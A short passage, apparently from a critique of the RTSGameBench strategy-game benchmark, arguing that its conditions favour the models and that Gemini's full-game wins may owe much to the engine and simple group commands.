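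RTSGameBench's conditions mostly help the models, so it supports the claim that current models make worse decisions than people in some of its tasks. It is weaker evidence about how much the models contribute when they win. Some of Gemini's wins in full games may depend heavily on the engine and the simple group commands, and the fixed-orders test in the list would show how many.
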